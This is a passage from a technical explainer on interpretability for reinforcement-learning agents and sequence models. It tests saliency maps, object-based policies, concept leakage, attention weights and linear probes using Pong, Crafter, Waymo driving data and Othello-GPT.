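The third case tested an impression from watching the maps that enemies in *Amidar* became more salient as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its object saliency were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved salient enemies closer or farther away, the correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. With another method, which blurs patches of the image, nearer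 enemies were a little more salient in ordinary play (correlations from −0.19 to −0.32), but after the interventions only one of the five enemies showed a significant effect, and it was small. Despite the impression the maps gave, an enemy's distance had little effect on its salience. The agent may still have been good at dodging nearby enemies, because the experiment measured only salience.

These 2019 results cover one type of agent in two games, and Atrey and colleagues describe their choice of agent as arbitrary because they were proposing a method. They advised treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means. But *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found in 2025 that researchers still typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

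*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) extends the approach beyond saliency to the value function, the part of an agent that estimates future reward. It uses *Crafter*, a survival game whose state an experimenter can edit directly. Mining a diamond in *Crafter* requires an iron pickaxe. If the value function has only learned that diamonds tend to accompany reward, adding a diamond should raise the estimate whatever the player is carrying. If it has learned how the game works, the estimate should rise significantly only when the player also has the pickaxe. The experimenter can test for this relation between the two objects by adding each alone and then both together.

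### The hidden paddle in Pong

Pong has produced the best-known failure of this kind. The survey by Atrey and colleagues includes a claim from a 2017 paper, based on saliency maps, that the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". The saliency maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seems to be what a competent player would attend to. The agents were different, so the two readings could both be right, but neither came with a test.

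Delfosse and colleagues trained their pixel-based agents on 20 million frames, in three separate runs. On average the agents won by 16.4 points, better than the human reference score of 14.6, while random play loses by 20.7. With no further training, the agents played a version of the game in which the enemy paddle is invisible but plays exactly as before. Their scores fell to the level of random play. Agents trained with a different algorithm did about as badly. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) shows a frame from such a game in which the agent moves down and misses the ball, although the ball is visible.

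The clue had come from another kind of agent, which receives a list of objects and relations and whose policy the researchers could convert into a readable decision tree. The tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the enemy's and largely ignored the ball. This works in the ordinary game because the enemy follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer the enemy paddle as a cue because the game draws the ball with a flicker, which makes it less reliable. The enemy paddle is a *shortcut*, a cue that correlates with the intended one in training and that the policy relies on instead.

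To test whether an agent can play well against an opponent it cannot see, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects before training. The resulting agents could play both the ordinary game and the one with the hidden paddle, mostly by returning shots that are hard for the enemy to catch. The ball and the agent's own paddle therefore provide enough information to play.

The possibility that the screen was just too unfamiliar is harder to dismiss. The agents had trained with two paddles in view, and a network may behave erratically when one disappears, whatever it normally uses that paddle for. Hiding the paddle, like painting it out for a saliency score, changes the picture but not the positions in memory. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the enemy paddle visible but stopping it once it has returned the ball, so only the combination of positions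 is unusual. Dillies and colleagues report that performance drops in this version too, which makes the shortcut a much more convincing explanation. A sharper test would place the enemy paddle 30 pixels lower, leave the ball's path unchanged, and check whether the agent's paddle also ends up lower. An agent that follows the enemy should end up too low, whereas a confused one could miss the ball in any direction.

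### Why more ordinary frames would not have helped

Averaging the maps over a million frames of normal play would not have made them more informative. Let b, e and p be the distances from the top of the screen to the ball, the enemy paddle and the agent's own paddle. Suppose one policy moves down when b > p and another moves down when e > p. They make the same move on any frame where b = e. If b = e on every frame in the data, any score computed only from those frames and the policy's moves on them must be the same for both policies, however many frames there are.

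In the real game the agreement is imperfect but close enough. The 99.6% correlation leaves a typical gap of about 9% of the spread in the ball's height, or about 4 pixels if the height is spread evenly over the 156-pixel range that Delfosse and colleagues give. The gap may be somewhat different when a skilled agent plays. The two policies make different moves only when the agent's paddle is inside the gap, and even then the difference rarely matters, because the paddle is 16 pixels tall. A small amount of noise in the scores would hide the difference. This argument need not apply to scores computed by erasing or moving one object at a time, but computing them requires running the network on unfamiliar frames, which is also the drawback of fixed replacement values.

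Ordinary frames can also mislead a program that tries to learn the rules of the game itself. Dillies and colleagues recorded about 8,000 steps of a person playing Pong and had a program search for simple formulas that describe how each object moves. Because the enemy paddle's speed nearly always matches the ball's, the program chose a formula in which the enemy moves at the ball's speed. The true rule, that the enemy moves toward the ball's height, is more complicated and fits ordinary play only slightly better. Among other remedies, they propose changing the ball's speed and checking what the enemy does.

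### Deleting road users

Research on self-driving cars offers a larger test, with a different kind of human list. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict a vehicle's path from a road map and the recent movements of nearby road users. These models only forecast, but people explain their output in the same way, by naming the road users that mattered.

The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic scenes recorded by self-driving cars. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the recording vehicle. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as marked if any one of the five chose it. Even so, only 13% of road users were marked in the average scene. The researchers then deleted the unmarked road users and ran the forecasts again. The models receive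 road users as a list, so the researchers could delete them without editing any pixels. If the marks are right, the vehicle would have taken the same path without the deleted road users, and a good forecast should not change.

Deleting the unmarked road users changed the forecasts. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest proposal. The deletion changed this error by 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the model. These percentages include both increases and decreases in error. For one model, MultiPath++, the error changed by an average of 0.141 meters per scene, or 37.5%, but the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 meters, or 5%, because 43% of the forecasts improved. The error changed very little in most scenes and by more than a meter in a few.

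The percentages also depend on how many road users are deleted. Averaged over the models, deleting all the marked road users changed the error by 0.145 meters, and deleting all the unmarked ones changed it by 0.131. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many unmarked road users as there were marked ones, the change fell to 0.051 meters. The marked road users therefore mattered nearly three times as much as an equal number of unmarked ones, and the models were more in line with human judgment than a reader would conclude from the headline number.

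Roelofs and colleagues consider several reasons for the remaining sensitivity. The models may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant parking lot, or they may have seen few nearly empty scenes in training. Deleting the unmarked vehicles sometimes led to forecasts that broke the rules of the road map, which suggests that the model had been using other vehicles to infer where it could drive. A parked car could therefore be irrelevant to the human driver but still help the model locate the road.

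The marks are open to question. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the marks leave out indirect effects. The original instructions did not call for marking the first car in a line of traffic, for example, even though its braking would eventually slow the vehicle behind the line. People also judged road users one at a time, while the test deleted them in groups. If two pedestrians block the way, only removing both has an effect, as with the two ghosts in the previous section, so a forecast that changes when both are deleted may be correct.

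Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians, where they could delete anyone and observe what the others did. When they removed more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbors together, the pedestrian under study often did change course. They then removed neighbors one at a time and compared the true effects with the effects six forecasting models predicted. The models' errors were 7 to 23 times smaller for irrelevant neighbors than for those with a direct influence. The models mainly erred by underestimating real influences, especially indirect ones.

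A low error on irrelevant neighbors shows little by itself, though, because a model that ignored everyone else on the road would pass the Waymo deletion test perfectly, as Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) note in *Curb Your Attention*. When they reran the test, they found changes of 19.5% and 21.5% for two versions of a newer model, MTR, and 9.4% to 16.0% for versions of a model they had designed to filter out irrelevant road users. A test of this kind also needs to check that deleting the road users that matter changes the forecast.

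*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) tested deleting the unmarked road users and deleting the marked ones. Deleting the unmarked ones changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for another model, EDA, while deleting the marked ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Newer models still respond to road users that people consider irrelevant, but far less than to the ones people marked. The figures for MTR differ between the two reruns, so they also depend on how each group trained and evaluated the model.

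Jost and colleagues also computed a Shapley value for each road user's contribution to the accuracy of the forecast. The marked road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve it. This is compatible with the large effect of deleting them, since a road user can strongly influence a forecast and make it worse. The researchers then trained one model, QEANet, five times on the same data from different random starting points. The scores for which road users were helpful differed between the five versions almost as much as random guesses would, although each version gave consistent results when rerun. The list of road users was the same every time, so the scores depended on the individual network. An explanation such as "the cyclist improved the forecast" may therefore hold for one trained network but not for another trained on the same data.

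### The list behind the test

All these experiments use variables that people chose. Toybox lets a researcher move the bricks because a programmer wrote a game with bricks in it, and the driving test depends on human opinions about who influenced whom. A skeptic could say that the experiments therefore depend on a designer's list, just as the explanations do. Atrey and colleagues partly agree, noting that an agent's own concepts may be quite different from the variables in the game's program.

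They answer that the procedure can expose such a mismatch, and the results support them. People supplied the concept of a tunnel, and the salience did not behave as it would if that concept fit. The bright-pixel counter from the first section is a simpler example of the difference. Erasing the ball can give it a high score, but moving it up and down within the right half of the screen has no effect on the paddle, so the claim that the policy follows the ball's height is false. Both experiments were described using the word "ball", but only the second could show that it was the wrong description.

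A failed test does not reveal the right description. After the *Breakout* experiment, nobody knew what the salience around the tunnel depended on, beyond its location. A successful test is ambiguous too, because an intervention changes everything tied to its target. If the agent's paddle follows the ball to a new height, the policy may be using the ball's height, its distance from the paddle or its distance from the bottom wall. Further experiments can separate some of these, for instance by moving the ball and the paddle together to keep the distance between them the same, but only if the experimenter has thought of the alternatives.

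The variables that nobody thinks to change are a more serious gap. Pong had been a standard test for years before Delfosse and colleagues hid the enemy paddle, even though the paddle was a large object already on everyone's list. A network could also rely on an unnamed combination of pixels, which an experimenter working through a list of named objects would have no reason to change.

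## Policies that receive objects and relations as input

A policy that receives only a list of named objects can't respond to an unnamed combination of pixels. The designer's list is part of the policy, so an attribution over its entries covers every input to the part that chooses the action. This is an advantage over explaining a pixel-based policy. But training determines how the network combines the entries, and an entry can carry more information than its label suggests.

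### Inside a SCoBot

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. The design extends the *concept bottleneck model*, a network in two parts. The first part turns an input x into a short list of labeled values c, such as the color or position of an object in a picture. The second part computes the output y from c alone:

x → c → y

A SCoBot has two such lists:

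frames → objects → relations → action

The researchers chose to describe each object by its class, current and previous positions, height, width, most common color and orientation. A user can delete an object, such as the score display, or a property, such as color.

Fixed formulas, also written by the researchers, then turn the objects into relations. A user can add or remove formulas, or forbid one for a particular pair of objects, such as the two paddles in *Pong*.

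Reinforcement learning trains only the final step, a small network with two layers of 64 units. An algorithm then copies the network's behavior into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single entries. In one frame of *Skiing*, the tree selects a right turn because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A user can follow this path through the tree. The threshold of 15 came from training, but the researchers chose to include the flag and to measure horizontal distance.

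A readable copy of a network may play quite differently from the network. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) converted networks of this kind into sets of if-then rules. In *Pong*, with the full list and exact object positions, the network won by an average of 17.4 points and the rules by only 4.8. A network with one hidden layer won by 17.0, while its rules lost by 15.8. The rules may therefore be a poor guide to a policy played by the network, although they describe the policy exactly when they are used to play the game.

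### Scores before and after revision

For each of nine games, Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on a shorter list, without the entries they considered unimportant. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

| Game | Full list | Revised agent | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| *Kangaroo* | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| *Skiing* | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
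| *Boxing* | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |

In *Pong*, the revision was the removal of the enemy paddle described in the previous section. It hardly changed the ordinary score.

The large gains in *Kangaroo* and *Skiing* are harder to interpret because the researchers also added rewards. The player in *Kangaroo* is a mother trying to reach her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing to him. Agents tended to learn to punch monkeys. The revised agents got extra reward for moving toward the joey. Deleting objects from the list would not have fixed the original incentive.

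In *Boxing*, the shorter list left out previous positions, speed and velocity, so the agent no longer received any information about how the boxers were moving, which may be why its score fell. Grandien and colleagues also found that a shorter list lowered the network's score in this game, from 93.0 to 78.8. An expert can be wrong about what a game requires, and in this case the drop in score was a sign of a possible mistake.

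### What the network can rebuild

A network can still use a relation after it is deleted from the input. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the object properties, their neural-network agents did significantly worse in only one of the nine games, *Seaquest*, while the decision trees did worse in six. The researchers' explanation is that a network can recompute the relations and a tree can't.

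A single unit can recover the deleted distance by subtracting the height of the agent's paddle from that of the enemy paddle. In the example frame from the first section, these heights are 105 and 118, so the unit outputs 13. A tree that checks one entry at a time can only approximate this comparison, with a long series of tests such as "is the enemy paddle lower than 110?" and "is the agent's paddle higher than 110?"

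The paper says that excluding the enemy from the distance formula forces the agent to rely on relevant cues such as the ball. This isn't true if the network still receives the enemy paddle's height. In the experiment, however, the researchers removed the enemy from the list entirely, which does prevent the policy from responding to it.

Recombination also limits what an attribution can show. Suppose the list contains the heights of the ball and the agent's paddle, and the first layer subtracts one from the other. All the later layers use the difference, but the attribution gives scores only for the two heights. The network might also compute something with no common name, such as a weighted mix of the ball's height and speed, and the scores would still measure only sensitivity to the listed entries.

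A network can also make up for missing information by memorizing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* describes agents trained on frames in which everything except the objects is blacked out. In *Riverraid*, where the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks, this removes the river. The agents still scored 7,939, compared with 7,849 for agents that saw the full screen. According to the paper, this is because an agent can learn the river by playing. When the researchers changed the river's layout, scores fell to 2,904 for the agents that couldn't see it and to 6,689 for those that could.

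An attribution for the first group would assign no importance to the river, because the river isn't in the input. Yet their flying apparently depended on where the river had been during training. An attribution can therefore cover every input and still miss something the policy relies on.

### Leakage

A labeled value in a bottleneck can carry information that has nothing to do with its label. Researchers call this *leakage*. Let c be the true values of the concepts, ĉ the values the network computes for them, and z something that isn't on the list. The concepts leak z if ĉ helps to predict z even for someone who already knows c. In the notation of information theory,

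I(ĉ; z | c) > 0

Suppose a bottleneck for *Pong* has an entry labeled "ball lower than paddle", which should be close to 1 when the statement is true and close to 0 when it is false. Let e be the height of the enemy paddle, scaled so that 0 is the top of the screen and 1 is the bottom. Whenever the statement is true, the first part of the network outputs

v = 0.90 + 0.05e

All these values are well above 0.5, so a test of the concept's accuracy would count them all as correct. But the second part can recover the enemy paddle's position by computing e = 20(v − 0.90). If v is 0.93, for example, e is 0.6. The policy could follow the enemy paddle even though the enemy isn't on the list, and an attribution would assign the enemy's influence to "ball lower than paddle".

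When both parts train together, the first can learn to pass hidden information to the second, because a hidden message that increases the reward will be reinforced. Training the first part separately and then freezing it removes that incentive, but some information may still leak. For example, a detector might be less confident about the ball's position near a wall, and the second part could use low confidence as a sign that a wall is close.

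One check is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and see whether the actions change. If they do, the policy was using the fractional values. Unchanged actions don't rule out leakage, because the detector's mistakes can also carry information. If the detector wrongly reports "ball lower than paddle" only when the enemy paddle is near the top, the rounded value still depends partly on the enemy paddle's position.

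SCoBots are less exposed to this problem. Their relations come from fixed formulas, so a distance computed from correct positions can't also encode color. Delfosse and colleagues contrast their design with one by Zabounidis and colleagues (2023), which has an optional extra channel that carries unlabeled information to the part that chooses the action. Delfosse and colleagues leave this channel out so that people can understand everything that part receives.

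Even fixed rules can give an entry a second meaning. The version Grandien and colleagues built has a set number of places for each class of object and fills them in order of distance from a key object such as the player. It discards extra objects and enters zeros for missing ones. A zero in the ball's entries can therefore mean that the detector missed the ball, and "enemy 1" may refer to different enemies in different frames. An analyst can at least look up these double meanings in the program.

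### The cost of getting the list

Most of the SCoBot experiments used nearly perfect lists from OCAtari, which reads the objects from the game's memory. The games' source code isn't public, so people had to work out which memory cells hold which properties. *HackAtari* (2024) notes that *Pong* stores the position of the enemy paddle in two different cells. Outside simulated games, there is usually no such memory to read.

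The alternative is to detect objects on the screen, which introduces errors. Grandien and colleagues trained a detector without labels. With two hidden layers and a shortened object list, their *Pong* network won by 16.8 points using the detector and by 19.0 using exact positions. In *Boxing*, with the full list, the score fell from 93.0 with exact positions to 65.0 with the detector. The detector was worst in *Skiing*, where it often labeled trees as the player, so an explanation that credits "the player's position" may refer to the position of a tree.

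Random errors seem to do less damage. When Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels, only the *Kangaroo* agents did noticeably worse. These simulated errors didn't include confusing one kind of object with another.

Long lists also take time to compute. Training took an average of 7.6 hours with the shortened lists, 12.5 hours with the full ones and 10.8 hours for pixel agents. In *Seaquest*, training with the full list took more than 25 hours. This gives designers a practical reason to delete entries before they know which ones the policy needs.

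### New colors and new rules

An object list can remove a shortcut that depends on how an object looks. For example, a list without colors stays the same when the player's character changes color. But the list doesn't separate two objects that move together, as Dillies and colleagues point out about the ball and the enemy paddle in *Pong*.

Blüml and colleagues tested both kinds of change with HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games. They make most of the changes by overwriting the game's memory. For example, in the "lazy enemy" version of *Pong*, the enemy paddle stops after returning the ball because HackAtari repeatedly resets it to its previous height.

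One of their object-based agents receives a black picture with a white box in place of each object. Its typical scores before and after a change, compared with those of a pixel agent trained by the same algorithm, were:

| Game and change | Pixel agent | White-box agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, player recolored red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| *Kangaroo*, monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |

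The *Boxing* result follows almost directly from the design, since the white boxes don't show the player's color. The other two results depend on what the agents learned. In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a road. When the cars stopped, people doubled their average score, but the white-box agent no longer got across at all. In *Kangaroo*, people scored five times as much without the dangers. The agents had probably learned to earn points by punching monkeys, which were among the dangers removed.

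SCoBots had the smallest overall drop across all the tests, about 20%, and lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops for all the object-based agents. IMPALA, a pixel agent, also lost much of its score but stayed above the human reference level on average, so object input isn't the only thing that affects how well an agent handles changes.

The form of the input can matter as much as which objects it includes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* compares three types of *Pong* agent, all trained on the ordinary game:

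| Input | Ordinary game | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Picture of the objects only | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents given a list did worst, losing almost every point in the altered games. The agents given pictures of the objects kept winning, even though their training input also included the enemy paddle. Removing the paddle from the list is therefore not the only way to avoid the shortcut.

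The paper's explanation is that image networks begin by combining nearby pixels. The ball bounces off the agent's paddle, so the two are often close together, while the enemy paddle is always on the far side of the screen. In a list, the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle are just numbers, and neither is closer to the agent's paddle. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nearness. For example, the pictures covered four frames and the list only two. The advantage of pictures was also inconsistent in other games.

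### Attention between entities

In some policies, the network learns how strongly to connect the objects. Each object, or *entity*, starts with a vector of numbers that describes it. An *attention* layer then updates each vector using information from the others. For entity i, the network computes a matching score sᵢⱼ with every entity j and converts the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

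Each entity j also has a message vⱼ, another vector computed from its description. The update for entity i is the weighted sum of these messages:

hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

If we draw the entities as points in a graph, αᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge from j to i. An edge weight of 0.9 from the ball to the agent's paddle means the ball's message gets 90% of the weight in the paddle's update. This doesn't by itself show that the agent moved mainly because of the ball.

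Researchers disagree about whether edge weights justify such conclusions. In their favor, the weights are part of the network's own computation, whereas an attribution is calculated separately afterward. The weights also vary from frame to frame, so they can show that a connection became stronger as two objects approached each other. A different network could have produced different weights, so the pattern isn't simply an artifact. But the weights into each entity always add up to 1, so the listed entities share all the weight whatever the network has learned.

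A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the messages can differ in size. Suppose the ball has a weight of 0.9 and a message of 1, while the enemy paddle has a weight of 0.1 and a message of 20. The ball contributes 0.9 to the update and the enemy paddle contributes 2.

Different weights can also lead to the same action. Suppose each message is the object's vertical position, measured from the top of the screen, with the ball at 120 and the enemy paddle at 118. Weights of 0.9 for the ball and 0.1 for the enemy paddle give 119.8, and the reverse gives 118.2. The agent's paddle is at 105, above both values, so the agent moves down in either case. In ordinary *Pong*, the ball and enemy paddle are nearly always this close in height, so good play doesn't determine which of them gets the larger weight.

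With several attention layers, entity labels become unreliable. After the first layer, the ball's vector may contain information about the enemy paddle, so a strong edge from "the ball" in the second layer could be passing on the enemy paddle's position. The vector is still labeled by the object it started from, much as a leaky concept keeps its original name.

An analyst can test an edge by setting its weight to zero, rescaling the others to add up to 1, and running the rest of the network again. If the action changes, that edge affected it, although the altered weights may be unlike any the network produced in training. If the action stays the same, that edge wasn't necessary for this move, but the same information may have arrived by another route.

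## Reading a chosen object from the network's activations

To find out whether a *Pong* agent trained on pixels encodes the ball's height, an analyst usually uses a probe to search the agent's hundreds or thousands of unlabeled activations.

### How a probe works

Suppose the agent plays 10,000 frames. For each frame, the analyst records the activations of one layer as a vector h and reads the ball's true height from the game's memory. The network itself stays fixed. The analyst then uses most of the frames to fit a formula that predicts the height from the activations. The simplest formula is a *linear probe*:

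predicted height = w · h + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, usually with one hidden layer.

The probe's score comes from its predictions on the remaining frames. For a quantity such as height, the score is usually R², the share of the variation in the true heights that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For categories, such as "ball present" and "ball absent", the score is usually accuracy.

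A high score shows that this kind of probe can recover the ball's height from this layer. People often also conclude that the network computed the height and uses it, which can be wrong for three reasons.

The probe may have computed the ball's position itself, since a powerful enough probe could find the ball in any layer that preserves the picture, even one with random weights. Or it may infer the position from something simpler in the input, such as the enemy paddle. Finally, the network may never use what the probe decodes.

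### Random labels as a check on the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these random labels in training, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

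A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second can learn almost any labeling of words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

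Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognize.

Random labels are an imperfect test of a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain anything that helps with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with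 Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control task with a measure of how short a message could convey the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated formula gets a worse score.

Control tasks are still in use, and a newer version suits *Pong* better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. The researchers shuffled the true labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

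In *Pong*, one could shuffle the ball's heights among frames in which the enemy paddle is at the same height. A probe that reads only the enemy paddle would do equally well on the real and shuffled heights, but a probe that reads the ball would do worse on the shuffled ones.

### The Othello board in black and white

The best-known probing study concerns Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. One player has black discs and the other white. A player must place each disc so that it and another of their discs enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs. The enclosed discs then change color, so one move can alter squares far from the new disc.

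Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of moves so far, such as "C4, E3", not the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, against 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate on the original test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

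The same question about a designer's list applies to Othello-GPT, although it isn't a game-playing policy in the usual sense because nobody trained it to win. Li and colleagues listed the 64 squares and gave each one three possible states: black, white or empty. They then trained probes to read the state of every square from the activations.

The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh of the network's eight layers, but about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

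The random network is a useful control because it shows that the nonlinear probe couldn't compute the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. It doesn't show that the trained network had computed black and white, because the probe could have built those labels from other variables the network had learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the possibility that the probe, not the model, computed the board.

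### Mine and yours

Nanda found the answer in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* by looking at individual neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One neuron responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. In both cases, D1 has an opponent's disc and E2 has a disc belonging to the player about to move. If the next square on the diagonal past D1 is empty, that player can legally move there.

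Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled the squares as mine, yours or empty. With these labels, a linear probe was more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an Othello network of their own and compared the two sets of labels using linear probes at every layer:

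| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The first column is flat, as though the network made no progress on the board after its first layer, but the second shows steady progress through the sixth layer.

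A little algebra explains why the first labels defeated a linear probe. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc's color c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t in any proportions, but it can't multiply them. Knowing m alone doesn't help either, because "mine" means black on half of the turns and white on the other half. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication with two hidden units, since

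m × t = |m + t| − 1

and each unit can supply one side of the absolute value. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned to combine these two facts. In support, Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on odd-numbered moves, when Black is usually to play, was almost perfect at reading black and white. It also worked reasonably well on the even-numbered moves once its answers were reversed.

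The ease of detecting empty squares also explains the 75% score. About 46% of the squares in a typical set of positions are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc at random would score 46% + 54%/2 = 73%. Nanda and colleagues found that their probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. A probe could therefore score close to 75% with almost no information about color, so the score alone doesn't show that the network had learned most of the board, or that it had learned the board imperfectly.

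The designer chose the labels black and white, which are natural for people watching a game. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between these labels and "current player" and "opponent", but the conversion requires a multiplication, which the flexible probe performed without anyone noticing. Its high score correctly indicated that the activations determine the board, but was misleading about the form in which they do so. The form matters because each part of the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, much as a linear probe does.

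Later work suggests that the finding extends beyond standard Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for mine, yours and empty also work on networks trained on variants of the game with different rules. They work somewhat less well on networks trained on two variants at once.

### Changing a square inside the network

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information it encodes. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to black. They repeated the edit in each later layer and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

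They counted as mistakes every illegal move the network included and every legal move it missed. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These results are far more specific than showing that changing the activations affects the output, because the new predictions match a particular board.

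But this experiment couldn't have revealed the problem with the labels. At any given move, turning a white disc black also turns a "yours" into a "mine", or the reverse, so the edit has the right effect whichever pair of labels the network uses. A successful intervention can confirm that a variable matters even when the variable is described incorrectly.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a single addition. A linear probe has a direction in activation space for each label, and they added a multiple of that direction to the activations h at each layer:

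h′ = h + α × (direction for "mine")

α sets the size of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 mistakes. This is better evidence for the new labels, because the same direction works on both players' turns. A fixed direction for "black" would have the intended effect on one player's turns and the opposite on the other's.

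The network doesn't use the board everywhere that a probe can find it. Hazineh and colleagues edited the activations one layer at a time to match a different board. The edits changed the predicted moves mainly when made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. The researchers suspect that the network has already used the board by then. They also trained one-layer networks, in which a probe could read the board well but editing it didn't steer the moves. The smallest of these still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A failed edit can mean that the edit was poorly made, but the same method worked in the middle layers of the larger network.

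Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of the game, from about move 30, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could first read the whole board correctly. This happened more often as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough near the end. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in endgames, so the network probably combines several methods.

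In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a finer test of how individual neurons use the squares. They fitted short decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the state of every square (mine, yours or empty), the latest move and the discs it flipped. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off neurons whose trees matched a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to a certain square legal. For moves outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of those where a different pattern did.

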